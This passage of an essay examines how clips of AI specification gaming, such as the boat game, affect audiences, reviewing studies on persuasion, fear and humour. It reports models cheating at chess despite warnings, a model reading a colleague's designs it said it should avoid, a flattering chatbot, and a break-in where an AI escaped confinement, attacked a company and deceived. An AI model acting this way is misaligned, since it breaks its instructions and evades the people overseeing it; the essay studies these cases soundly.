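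Clearer instructions reduce cheating more in some models than in others. Phan and colleagues also built tests covering ten kinds of task, and ran them again with the words "Don't cheat!" added to the prompt. Astra's average score for cheating fell from 47 percent to 3 percent and Fable 5.1's from 46 percent to 13 percent. The score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 75 percent to 59 percent, and in the chess task it cheated in 87 percent of games despite the warning, which ambiguous instructions can't explain.

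A reader of Hoang's post objected that a system that needs such exact wording is itself dangerous. Hoang could try many phrasings and see which one worked, but someone giving an agent a real job has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

### A test for any clip

The landscaper comparison suggests that a clip is evidence about the system if a reasonable person, given the same instructions in the same situation, would have known that the act was unwanted. Otherwise, the clip is mainly evidence about the instructions.

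Phan and colleagues designed their tasks around a similar standard. They point out that an interviewer who expects a candidate to work independently need not list every forbidden action, and that people also judge plagiarism and fraud by implied expectations. They tried to make success look possible, and they did not count a model as cheating if it only came across a way to cheat.

The boat fails this test because its agent received no instructions in words. Palisade's standard prompt is a borderline case, since thoughtful readers disagreed about it. Valentine's prompt is clearer, because an assessment of "your ability to play chess" would normally rule out asking an engine for moves, but the demand to beat the best algorithms makes that less certain. The games Gemini played after being told "Don't cheat!" pass easily. Phan and colleagues describe another case that easily passes, in which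 Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. It wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next step. The model had stated the expectation itself, as do the coding models that admit their shortcuts were unwanted.

Specialists arguing online are not the best judges of how a reasonable person would understand the instructions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion offered to bet that if ten randomly chosen people heard a description of Palisade's experiment without the words "cheating" or "hacking", more than half would say that the model had cheated. A survey would be a good way to settle the question if it showed people the exact prompt, since a summary could easily leave out the disputed details. News coverage has the same weakness. TIME quoted o1-preview's reasoning but not the full prompt, so its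 readers could not tell whether the model had overstepped its instructions or acted within a reasonable reading of them.

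## How audiences respond to concrete examples

No published experiment appears to have tested whether watching the boat recording, or any similar clip, changes what people believe. People who say that the clips persuade viewers, or put them off, are relying on only indirect evidence from studies of other material on different subjects, such as essays, news stories, campaign messages and jokes.

The closest thing to a direct test is a small pilot Noah Wilson ran in 2025. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked how it had changed their concern about catastrophe and support for federal regulation. One text explained that AI systems take goals literally, using the boat and the paused Tetris game as examples. The other three described experts' warnings, an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and an imagined future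 in which people gradually lose control of AI.

The text with the boat scored lowest on both measures. It scored 1.24 points for increased concern and 1.60 for support for regulation, while the loss-of-control story scored 1.88 and 2.04. But differences in concern this large would appear about 18 percent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well. Wilson would have needed roughly twice as many people to have a good chance of detecting differences of this size.

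The boat example also took up only one sentence of a long text, which also described a chatbot's threats and an imaginary AI that seeks more computing power, so nobody can tell what the boat contributed. (The text also wrongly said that Murphy's Tetris program was trained to avoid losing.) Wilson had no control group, and people asked whether a text affected them may say yes out of politeness.

Wilson found specification gaming more useful in conversation, where it often persuaded friends who asked why a machine without desires would ever behave unpredictably. The boat example may be better at answering that doubt than at alarming people who weren't already worried, but this is a guess from one person's experience.

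Wilson's participants read about the boat instead of watching it, so the example may have lost its main advantage. *Paper Summary* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, before and after a news article or video on the subject. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than articles. This study had no control group either, and its videos dealt directly with extinction, unlike the boat recording.

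### Understanding, belief, worry and support

A clip can help viewers understand specification gaming, convince them that the danger is credible, worry them, or persuade them to support doing something about it. Speakers tend to assume that each of these effects leads to the next, and researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans shows that perceived risk and support for regulation are loosely connected. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes the experiment, which was part of a master's degree at Oxford. Three groups read an article about AI catastrophe, written in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, and a control group read none. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. But readers found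 it less credible, and it did not produce the most support for regulation. All three articles increased that support, with no significant difference between them. Support seemed to depend partly on whether readers thought regulation would work. Fear did more to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development.

Johanna used only one article for each tone and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the details may not hold up. The overall pattern is still plausible, because someone can be frightened by a problem and reject the proposed solution.

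Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A clip can't add many people to majorities that large, though it might make the concern people already have stronger or better informed.

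The boat clip is mainly valuable as an explanation of specification gaming, but researchers have hardly tested whether it works as one. A good test would show viewers the clip, then describe several new cases and ask which ones were specification gaming. This would be more reliable than asking viewers whether they understood, because people often think they understand things that they don't. The test would be inexpensive, and it would show whether viewers had learned the general idea or only the one example.

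### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers the most encouraging evidence for concrete examples. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

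Both scripts began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and moved on to possible catastrophes before proposing government action. The July script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

When details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported "a sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering. It had expected present-day worries to make the larger risks believable, and had not foreseen needing an example of actual harm.

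The comparison does not isolate the effect of the example, because other parts of the script changed too. The July version included the claim that AI makes people dumber, which was poorly received because users did not think it was happening to them. The August version replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The August version also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. No control group heard the old script in August, and Engagious' summary gives no sample sizes or scores, so readers can't judge how large "sizable" was.

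In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so almost any reason that did not depend on those leaders might also have done better with conservatives than the executives' warnings did.

The boat recording might not persuade people even if the break-in did. Participants heard about a system that escaped its confinement, attacked another company and practised deception. The boat recording is also real, but it shows damage only to a boat in a computer game. Engagious' explanation, that people needed an example of actual harm, suggests that the recording would have been less persuasive than the break-in.

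The main change in August was in how credible participants found the danger. In July they had already backed all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". A campaigner who wants votes for a particular safety law may therefore not need viewers to believe in catastrophe.

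### Clips in which nobody gets hurt

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested the effect of describing victims more carefully, in an experiment with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem in statistics. Each participant read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

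Every story raised readers' concern, but stories about individuals raised it significantly more. Readers also rated those stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness accounted for the extra concern.

This result could count for or against the boat clip, which is vivid, with flames and collisions, but has no victim. Ward's team compared victims with statistics, and the victims' stories were also more vivid, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would respond to a vivid story without a victim. Researchers could test this by showing some people the boat and others a delivery robot that circles for points in the same way and knocks over a pedestrian.

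The most effective story, about a person poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was also the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of drawing on news reports. Vivid fiction can evidently raise concern at least as well as fact, which helps explain why the story of an imaginary drone killing its operator spread so widely. A clip's success with audiences is therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

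Greater concern about AI may not lead to greater support for new laws. In some experiments on other social problems, stories about individuals produced less support for policies to address those problems than statistics did.

For campaigners, the subject of a message may matter more than its vividness. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

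Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. Participants had to rank messages against one another, so a message could persuade many people and still finish last. The researchers also wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition, but did not observe whether anyone did. Another reason for caution is that focus group participants who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

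Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News reported that respondents worried much more about present risks, such as discrimination and disinformation, than about future catastrophe.

Of the well-known cases of specification gaming, the chatbot that learned to flatter its users is probably the closest to what people already care about. Trippenbach and colleagues found that more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60 percent) than on jobs (57 percent). The burning boat has nothing to do with anyone's job or children, but it makes a much more exciting clip than flattery does, and nobody has compared how audiences respond to the two.

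### "Just fix it" as a counterargument

Many people who watch the boat clip think of a fix within seconds. The polls in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggest that such an easy objection could cancel the clip's effect or even reverse it.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds in 2024. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and gave a second estimate. In the first round, where every argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that uneven would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

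When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up slightly overall. In the main round, with 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments, so something else could have differed between the rounds, but the counterarguments are the most obvious explanation.

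Viewers of the boat clip can think of patching the bug even if the speaker doesn't mention it. One reader of the polls suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which for a clip would mean showing the patch as well as the exploit. William Punch's story about carbon atoms already includes both, because after the team stopped the algorithm from breaking one law of physics, it broke another. Such a story might persuade viewers whose first thought is to fix the bug more than the boat clip does, though this is untested.

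The polls also give a reason to distrust small effects in this field. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third worst at raising people's risk estimates but third best on how compelling people found it. About 45 people saw each argument, so the rankings are rough. Even so, researchers can't assume that people who call a message compelling have followed its reasoning, because an irrelevant argument performed much like the serious ones. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their risk estimate from 26 percent to zero.

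Among the serious arguments, those about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates the most, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, possibly because it mentioned a 5 percent chance of extinction. The median participant had started at 11 percent, so the experts may have sounded reassuring.

### Newcomers and experts

Newcomers are probably easier to persuade than experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk and discussion about Soares's book, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Of 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and already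 had a median risk estimate of about 50 percent, so the result may not apply to people who come across a clip by chance.

Experts also start from different ideas about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

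Field then gave participants a short passage to read. Some got a warning from a prominent researcher or a dramatic account of the near future, while others got a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed whichever passage people read, and the small shift towards concern could have been due to chance.

The two clusters suggest how the same clip could confirm opposite views, although none of the passages was a clip. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may see a badly adjusted tool that an engineer should correct, while someone who thinks of it as an agent may see an early and harmless example of a machine pursuing the wrong goal. If so, the clip would reinforce their disagreement. This is consistent with the experts who find every demonstration obvious, but Field did not test it.

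Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the participants who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. If Field is right, a clip that teaches a basic concept could be useful even to professionals. But worry about AI could equally explain the familiarity, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about 10 percent of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

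### Does being funny help?

Loopholes amuse people even when no machine is involved. BOLD, a website about child development, describes a study of 108 children aged 4 to 9 who heard stories such as one about Bo, whose father tells him to get in the tub. Bo climbs into the empty tub and keeps playing with his toys. The children found loopholes like this funnier than obeying or refusing. Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers, compares loopholes to puns, because both combine two things that don't go together. A loophole combines cooperating with not cooperating. The boat fits this description well, since it earns points without racing.

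Adults react similarly, but only when the stakes are low. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked 360 American adults to judge short scenes on scales from 0 to 10. In one harmless scene, a man whose housemate forbids bouncing balls in the kitchen bounces his in the living room. Participants thought the person making such a request would find the loophole about 1.1 points funnier than a refusal, and that it would cause about 1.1 points less trouble. In other scenes, the loophole involved a moral wrong. For example, a man told to put back a package he has taken from a neighbour's porch does so, then steals a different one. Participants rated these loopholes no funnier than refusals and just as bad.

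Parece and colleagues mention specification gaming as the machine version of this behaviour, but they studied people who misunderstood on purpose, which the boat could not do. If the pattern also holds for machines, viewers would laugh at the boat and judge it leniently, but find the Hugging Face break-in neither funny nor excusable. That would help explain why many of Engagious' participants were horrified.

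Schiro notes in *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* that humorous appeals attract attention and that people often share them on social media, but that the evidence on whether they persuade is conflicting. In *Not a Problem*, McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015) found that people who saw humorous public service announcements judged a social issue less important than people who saw serious ones on the same subject. The researchers had predicted this because people associate humour with situations that are not serious.

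Humour may affect persuasion in two ways that partly cancel out. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* reports that people agreed more with satirical messages when they found them funny, but also took humorous messages less seriously, which made them agree less. There was no clear overall effect. However, *Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, a review of research on health messages, includes experiments in which jokes weakened false beliefs about contraception and vaccines.

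The severity of the threat also seems to affect how people respond to humour. *Using Humor to Promote Social Distancing on Tiktok During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that humour made people more willing to engage with a message online, but only when the disease was in a mild phase. In a severe phase, it made them less willing to protect themselves offline. By analogy, the boat may have been a good choice in 2016, when AI agents could do little damage, and a worse one after a real attack. This is conjecture, because none of these humour studies was about AI.

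How viewers interpret a clip may depend on the words around it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed people pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film robots, together with text that presented AI as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The pictures affected opinions only in combination with the text. OpenAI has published the boat animation both as an amusing failure in a video game and as background to a break-in by its own agents. Showing each version to a different group would test whether the caption changes what viewers learn from the animation.
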